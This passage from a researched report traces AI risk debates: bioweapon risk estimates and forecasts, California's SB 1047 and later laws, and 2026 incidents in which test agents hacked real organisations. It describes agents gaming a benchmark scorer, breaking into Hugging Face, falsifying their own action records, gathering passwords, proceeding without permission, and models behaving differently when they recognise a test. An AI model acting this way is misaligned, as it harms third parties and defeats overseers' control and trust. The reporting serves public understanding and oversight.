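12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) = 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which would make the increase about 21,000 a year. The figure of 12,000 is probably lower because the headline figures are medians, the middle results from 100,000 simulations. If three equally likely simulations gave 1,000, 2,000 and 30,000 deaths a year, the median would be 2,000 but the average would be 11,000. When a few simulations produce far more deaths than the rest, as they do here, the median is lower than the average, so 12,000 is not the average increase, let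 alone the worst case.

Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability after AI passes the thresholds is wide, from 0.15% to about 13%. The least certain input is how many people would want to cause an epidemic, which no laboratory trial can measure.

Righetti values the extra deaths in the estimate at about $100 billion a year, just enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimate at Righetti's request and gave lower median answers, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. At the same value per life, that increase comes to about $53 billion, which is below OpenAI's threshold. People using the same method could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the threshold is met.

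The thresholds are also hypothetical, and nothing in the Active Site trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 had passed them. The first threshold would be met if AI raised the success rate on a complete procedure by ten percentage points. In the trial, which used easier tasks, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI than without it.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI were to match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

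Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this score until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then found, with SecureBio's help, that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% estimate may not be what they would say now, because they gave it when they thought such a score was years away and presumably expected AI to be much more capable in other respects by then. The following summer's laboratory trial, in which participants could use o3, found little practical benefit.

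In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast that trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Superforecasters were the closest, at 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to help much more than it did.

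After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of participants using AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

| Forecast | Event | Chance per year | If AI became much more helpful |
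|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0%, if AI passes both thresholds |
| Williams and colleagues | Epidemic caused by people, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5%, if AI matches the best experts on the virology test |
| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak caused by people, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7%, if a new trial finds that AI makes success five times as likely |

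These estimates are closer than one might expect, but they are for different events. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, for example, so part of their 0.3% has nothing to do with terrorists or AI. The sources are also not independent, because Righetti wrote the GovAI estimate, helped to write the 2025 survey and was a senior author of the Active Site trial.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies also kept their best models private and made those models' safeguards hard to bypass, and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Relying on private, well-protected models looks weaker now that a downloadable model scores more than twice as high as experts on the virology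 test, which makes DNA screening more important.

### How Amodei's forecast fared

In July 2023, Amodei warned that AI without safeguards might give attackers the knowledge they lacked within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026.

The forecast did well on knowledge. Within two years, models were outscoring nearly all the virologists who took a test in their own speciality, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give dangerous help. People who dismissed the forecast because the chatbots of 2023 were unreliable underestimated how quickly the models would improve.

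But Amodei had spoken of "all the missing pieces". In the summer of 2025, with the safety filters off, models still gave beginners bad advice on basic decisions, and 73 of the 77 people who had AI failed to finish the core tasks. The models available by July 2026 were considerably better, but Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as yet to be done that November. The trial doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because he predicted a risk rather than a certainty, but it suggests that AI had not supplied all the pieces by the earlier of his two dates. Nobody has published good evidence about the later one.

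Official and semi-official accounts from the summer of 2026 expressed different degrees of certainty. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), published in July, states that language models "can now provide meaningful technical guidance" at every stage of engineering a pathogen, and that AI shortens work that once required years of expertise and costly laboratories. The claim about guidance is defensible if guidance means information. The claim that AI shortens the work goes well beyond what trials with beginners have shown, though AI may help trained scientists more, and those trials did not include them.

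RAND was more cautious in a report that August. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND still recommended nine measures to control dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect misuse early and deter attackers. One idea was to give only legitimate scientists access to the biological data most open to misuse. Guerra acknowledged the value of open data for curing disease, and Axios noted that restrictions could slow research.

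## Governments turn from safety to competition, 2024 to early 2026

While researchers tested whether AI could help people make weapons, legislators debated whether to require AI companies to run such tests. The debate was fiercest in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies by its governor's count. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in 2023.

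### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's executive order. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, so the bill would not have covered any model then on the market.

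Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangers. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". From 2026 an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could sue.

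Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This wording comes close to putting loss of control into criminal law. It also avoids the question of whether a machine can intend anything, because the test is only how the law would treat a human who did the same.

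The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion put the idea of uplift into legal terms, and it resembles the first of 1a3orn's tests for claims about open models.

### Who opposed it, and why

The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, according to Fortune (2024), and so did Musk. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought it would harm small developers. Google and Meta wrote to Senator Wiener to object, and several leading Democrats in Congress opposed their own party's bill. Some of them asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, complaining that it dealt with the most extreme harms imaginable and neglected deepfakes and disinformation, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported.

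Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the fullest case against the bill in a letter posted by the committee (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024). She wrote that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", although there was ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation and little of mass casualties. She thought it premature to attach liability to tests for critical harms, because no standard tests existed yet. She also feared that developers would stop publishing open models if they were liable for what others did with them.

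This was the distraction argument, now used as a reason to reject a particular law, and it had gained some unlikely supporters. In its own letter of opposition, OpenAI (2024) cited Lofgren, argued that the federal government should handle biological and nuclear dangers, and suggested that states concentrate on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Critics in 2023 had accused AI companies of the opposite tactic, talking about catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms.

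Senator Wiener answered that the bill focused on severe but tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down a power grid, not on "Terminator" scenarios. He added that California's legislature normally handles one problem per bill. About 30 other AI bills were still pending, several of them on deepfakes and discrimination, and some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those too.

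The point about the other bills is a strong reply to the charge of neglect. The point about "Terminator" scenarios is less convincing, because the bill covered models that act without supervision, and the Assembly committee had praised it as a framework for oversight in the face of lost control "potentially resulting in human extinction". On pathogens, Senator Wiener relied mainly on the judgement of experts, including Kevin Esvelt. The controlled trials that RAND and OpenAI had published by then found no statistically significant benefit from AI, so Lofgren was right that the evidence was thin. But eight months later AI outscored nearly all the virologists on a test of their own speciality, so the evidence available in August 2024 was a poor guide to what AI could do the following year.

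Lofgren misread the provision on "kill switches". She wrote that they would let a developer disable products that other firms had built on its models, but the bill only required developers to be able to shut down models they still controlled. Her worry about open models was better founded, and the committee, which supported the bill, had found a related problem. Under the version it studied, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until somebody had retrained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. OpenAI's documentation implied that far less retraining could start to change a model's behaviour, about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with the 13 trillion on which GPT-4 had reportedly been trained. A developer could hardly guarantee that a model would stay safe after every change that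 small.

Anthropic had asked for amendments and got many of them, including the removal of a proposed new regulator. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". In the letter, signed by Amodei, the company warned of serious misuse in as little as one to three years. Amodei had given senators a range of two to three years in July 2023, so the earliest date was almost the same, but the latest was now August 2027, about a year later than before.

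### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law on large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for imposing strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

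The objection about small models is a good one, particularly for biology. Biden's executive order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But the veto left both small and large models without a rule. The objection about settings is weaker, because it applies better to present harms than to catastrophic ones. Whether an AI system treats people unfairly depends on whether an employer or a hospital uses it to make decisions about them, but a chatbot that can teach someone to make a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person can use it.

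Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. He also recruited experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### "AI opportunity"

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending developers' duty to report safety tests to the federal government. Three days later, he signed a new order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

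On 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance took that message to the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His four main points were American leadership, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and jobs (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). None concerned pandemics or loss of control. The Washington Times (2025) highlighted his line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window", a caveat that many reports left out but Hodges (2025) included in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

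Vance argued that restrictions on AI would unfairly benefit the companies already on top, as some critics of the extinction warnings had said about Altman's proposal for licences. He saw this as a reason to regulate less, whereas Gebru and her colleagues wanted stricter rules for the companies.

More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the end of the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Britain also refused, partly because its government thought the statement included too little about national security.

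Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study, followed by cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change. The announcement did not mention loss of control, but the institute kept working on it and that July launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

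In June the American government similarly renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept biosecurity in its remit. On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Vance had promised, titled *Winning the Race*. Most of it concerned data centres, chips, exports and cutting regulation, but one short chapter warned that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommended that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. These recommendations kept the most practical biological measure in Biden's order and went further in one respect.

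The plan barely addressed loss of control as Hinton or Bengio meant it. It did recommend research into how models work and how to control them, because the armed forces could not rely on systems whose behaviour nobody could predict. Researchers worried about rogue AI could use that funding for much the same work.

Governments continued to take the pandemic scenario seriously as their priorities shifted to competition, for the same reasons that had helped it in 2023. It involves enemies and weapons, so a government that wants to win the AI race can address it without slowing down. Present harms received less attention. Bias was dropped from the British institute's remit, and the US Action Plan told officials to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the US government's guidelines on AI risk. A new political interest in growth, security and free speech seems to have displaced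 these concerns in 2025, rather than warnings of extinction, since the people making those warnings lost influence in the same months.

### What the laws still covered

Legislators continued to write both scenarios into law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

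In California, Senator Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and audits, and its ban on releasing dangerous models. The signed law is mainly about openness, although CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* describes the bill as making companies test their models. The largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

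New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Text | How large the harm must be | Weapons | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or for some harms $500 million of damage | Creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A crime-like act with limited human supervision |
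| EU code of practice, July 2025 | No fixed number | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or worse | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon | Evading the control of developer or user, or an unsupervised cyberattack or crime-like act |
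| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | Creating or using such a weapon | A crime-like act with no meaningful human intervention |

The EU code is the broadest of these texts. It also names cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk extends to fundamental rights and "society as a whole". Companies therefore have to judge how serious a harm must be to count. The American laws set numerical thresholds, which are easier to apply but surprisingly low. In California, a "catastrophic risk" can involve just over 50 deaths, fewer than a single airliner crash can cause and far fewer than a pandemic can.

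SB 53 names loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The evasion must also contribute to deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale. Developers must report some lesser incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Like SB 1047, the law excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere.

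Laws on present harms also advanced over the same period. In 2024, California passed laws that protected performers from digital copies of themselves and required large AI companies to label synthetic images. A 2025 California law required companion chatbots to respond safely to users who mention suicide. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but later postponed it. EU bans on uses of AI such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions took effect in February 2025. The same legislatures were able to pass both kinds of law within months of each other, though this does not show that they did enough.

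In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal moratorium would have blocked enforcement of laws on deepfakes and hiring as well as SB 53, which gave the two camps that had quarrelled in 2023 a common opponent.

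### "AI 2027" and a call for prohibition

Campaigners kept loss of control in the news after politicians had mostly stopped mentioning it. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", an imagined history of the next few years. In it, a company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its research, and each generation of agents helps to build the next. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Agent-2's goals mostly match those of its makers, Agent-3's don't but it is not hostile, and Agent-4 works against them.

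When OpenBrain's staff find evidence of this, the story splits into two endings. In one, they slow down and rebuild the system so that they can oversee it. In the other, they keep going for fear of falling behind China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The second ending combines loss of control with an engineered pandemic, although no terrorist is involved.

Unlike the extinction statement, "AI 2027" laid out a sequence of steps that readers could dispute one at a time. Each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true but, as with the AI Impacts questions, easier to believe. "AI 2027" presented the story as one possible course of events, and Kokotajlo thought at the time that 2028 was a better guess than 2027.

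Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether America might need to pause, he worried that China would continue and end up in control of the technology. His answer suggests that the scenario can also persuade readers to race faster, even though the same reasoning leads to disaster in its darker ending.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a blunter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, as did Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The range of signatories suggests that concern about superintelligence was not confined to one party or to Silicon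 Valley.

Altman and Amodei, who had both signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one, which would have forbidden what their companies were trying to build. The earlier statement had asked nothing of those companies. Their absence supports the critics who thought the 2023 statement had committed its signers to little. It also counts against the theory that all talk of extinction benefits the industry, since its leaders recognized that this statement would not. No government adopted the prohibition, and the statement did not explain who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

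### Amodei's two essays

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei tried to explain why politicians had lost interest in AI safety. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest during 2023 and 2024, which he called "the peak of worries about AI risk". He called their quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks "doomerism". He thought a backlash was inevitable because they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By 2025 and 2026, opportunity was driving many political decisions, although he thought real danger was much nearer than it had been three years earlier.

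Amodei's dates fit political speech fairly well but legislation badly, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all came after concern about AI risk had supposedly peaked. He also offers no evidence that the doomers caused the backlash. A new American president, rivalry with China and heavy investment in AI would probably have been enough to cause it. In California, opponents of SB 1047 talked mostly about start-ups, open models and federal authority.

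The essay makes a more moderate case for worry than Yudkowsky does. Amodei doubts that training will inevitably produce a machine that seeks power, because Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training text and do not pursue a single goal. He thinks strange and destructive behaviour could arise in many other ways, for instance if a model absorbed the plots of stories about machines that rebel. His argument therefore depends less on the premise that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, but the danger is also harder to estimate because he names no particular mechanism that researchers could measure.

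On pandemics, he adds that people able to make a biological weapon tend to have long training, stable careers and a lot to lose, so few of them want to make one. If AI gave the same ability to angry and undisciplined people, the number of likely attackers could rise faster than the number of capable people. Righetti's estimate instead assumes that most newcomers would be less likely than trained biologists to try. Nobody has good data on which assumption is right, and the choice makes a large difference to the estimated risk.

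Reviewers disagreed about how to take a warning about AI from the head of a company that sells it. Quartz described the essay as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings. Amodei's main legal proposal was modest. It would require companies to disclose their tests and safety plans, as SB 53 does, and add stricter rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

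By June Amodei thought it had. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for outside experts to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others arrive sooner. The government could block the release of a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. This is stricter than SB 1047, which would have let developers judge their own models first, with audits and legal action afterwards. Amodei, who mistakenly calls that bill "a 2024 California law", says that in 2024 nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good rules for them.

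Most of the new evidence was about hacking. Amodei's main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security weaknesses had alarmed governments and banks that spring. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". The case for mandatory tests of those two dangers therefore still rested on extrapolation, as it had in his 2023 testimony, although three years of rapid progress had made that extrapolation more reasonable.

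The January essay also points to a difficulty with the June proposal. Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes recognised that it was in a safety test. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internals so that it would treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. Examiners can find out whether a model can explain virology by marking its answers to hard questions, but to find out whether it would evade human control they have to watch how it behaves, and a model that recognises the test may pass without being safe.

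## AI break-ins, insiders' warnings and the official response, July to December 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, which gave people debating loss of control a real event to discuss. The companies had been measuring how well the models could hack, the ability that had most worried Amodei in June.

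### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems and that it had already reported the attack to the police. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. The main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

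OpenAI had given the models exercises from ExploitGym, a standard set of hacking tasks. Each task requires a model to exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the limits of the models' hacking ability.

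Other safeguards were missing for weaker reasons. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to trouble, but did not run them on these tests. The current version of those programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The models also lacked the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. In later experiments, these could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

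Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to message each other. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

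Their reason for attacking was odder than early news reports suggested. Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But some had read the benchmark's published description and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

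OpenAI initially thought that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. METR found that most of them were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the answers they already had would have passed without the break-in.

Some agents described the attack in their reasoning as clearly unethical and stayed out of it. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack real infrastructure, then carried on when a fellow agent posted the word "GO", as if that were authorisation. METR also found agents researching ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trial falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,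 that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring, but investigators rely on the records that agents were looking for ways to falsify.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. A team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access during training in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what those signs meant. They made repairs and let the tests resume. After entering Hugging Face's systems, agents gained full control of a research computing cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests, and the next day they connected the activity with Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face had lost some passwords and a limited amount of internal data, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

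### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 earlier test runs and found six in which models had entered the systems of three organisations, mistaking real companies for part of a test. Anthropic already knew of the opposite problem, that a model might behave well only because it recognised a safety test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to find a flag on a fictional network. Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The models kept their safety training, but Anthropic had not applied the filters and monitoring it uses for its public products.

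Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the intrusion.

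Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It had told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake. A spokesperson for Irregular denied that the model had escaped or done anything sophisticated (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that month, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called the incident an "autonomous attack" and questioned Meta's containment and monitoring.

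Google had similar cases from May. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Google knew about them in July but confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google's model had stopped each time after detecting that it was in a real company's systems, and Google considered this a reason not to tell the public.

American law apparently did not require OpenAI to disclose its incident either. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to incidents that risk deaths, injuries or damage above their thresholds. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the break-in, but the amended version the governor signed did not. If OpenAI had also kept quiet, Anthropic might never have begun the review that uncovered its own incidents.

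### Whether this was loss of control

Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, control is lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it, and none of these incidents meets that standard. OpenAI's case better fits the EU code's wording, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct or shut down a model. From 8 to 19 July the company could have stopped the tests, but the people in charge did not know they needed to. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident falls somewhere between an easily contained deviation and a "bounded" event, which is contained at great cost. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and described loss-of-control incidents as a possibility.

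Experts argued mostly about whether to call the model "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word because the model had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thought the word fair if it meant behaviour far outside what the developer intended, but neither he nor Woodward attributed malice to the model.

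Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that nuclear operators often physically disconnect dangerous systems from the internet. OpenAI had left its test environment with a connection for downloading software. A Platformer columnist took the other side in *A big week for AI denialism*, complaining that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

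Human error explains nearly everything in the Anthropic and Meta cases. The models had an instruction to attack, an open connection and, at least in Anthropic's tests, an assurance that the target was fictional. Human error explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where the agents found previously unknown flaws to get out, and some wrote that they were exceeding their task and then went ahead. A properly sealed environment would have stopped them without changing what they were trying to do.

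The incident is also the best evidence up to that point on the premise that most goals favour gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and it supports about half of it. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group, much as Bostrom's theory predicts. But some also volunteered to end their own runs early, at the risk of failing their tasks, so that the others could learn something about the scorer from the result. The incident therefore fits Gallow's doubts about self-preservation but not those about resources. The agents' willingness to end their runs isn't entirely reassuring, since a group whose members give themselves up for it could be harder to stop than a single agent that resists shutdown.

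OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then rewarded it. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. Both trends support the premise that training can produce aims nobody intended. They come from a frontier model, whereas Højmark and colleagues studied the older o3.

METR's investigation was limited. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed only to certain questions, which excluded the agents' takeover of its own cluster. The investigators could not run the main model, and because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on AI to read them. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did much of this reading. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though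 METR states that the text notes any important removals.

METR admits it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again. Its main findings are still credible because they are detailed and unflattering to the company that supplied the evidence. But an investigator who needs a company's permission to return is in a weaker position than an air-crash inspector, who needs no such permission.

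### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

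Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and had moved into safety research a week before he left. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up shares he would have received two months later. That makes it hard to accuse him of advertising the company, although he could be sincere and still be wrong. His complaint was narrower than many retellings suggest. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

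By the next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment means making a model's aims match what its developers intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

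By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to a Fortune (2026) article that began, "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Coxon gave interviews to Wired, Axios and CBS News. CNN also aired an interview on the subject, and Gary Marcus addressed his rebuttal that month to the network's presenter Anderson Cooper.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei joined in with a letter, "We must pace the frontier". According to ABC News, he warned that unless companies worked longer on safeguards, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, and set out a plan for companies and governments. Anthropic had published its report on attempted misuse of Claude, including in biology, that week. Altman and Musk then also supported slowing down. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but Altman had signed neither that letter nor the 2025 call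 for a prohibition.

The letter had no obvious immediate effect on the pace of work. In an October assessment at Anthropic, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, although much of the work it measured must have begun before September.

### What the insiders knew and what they predicted

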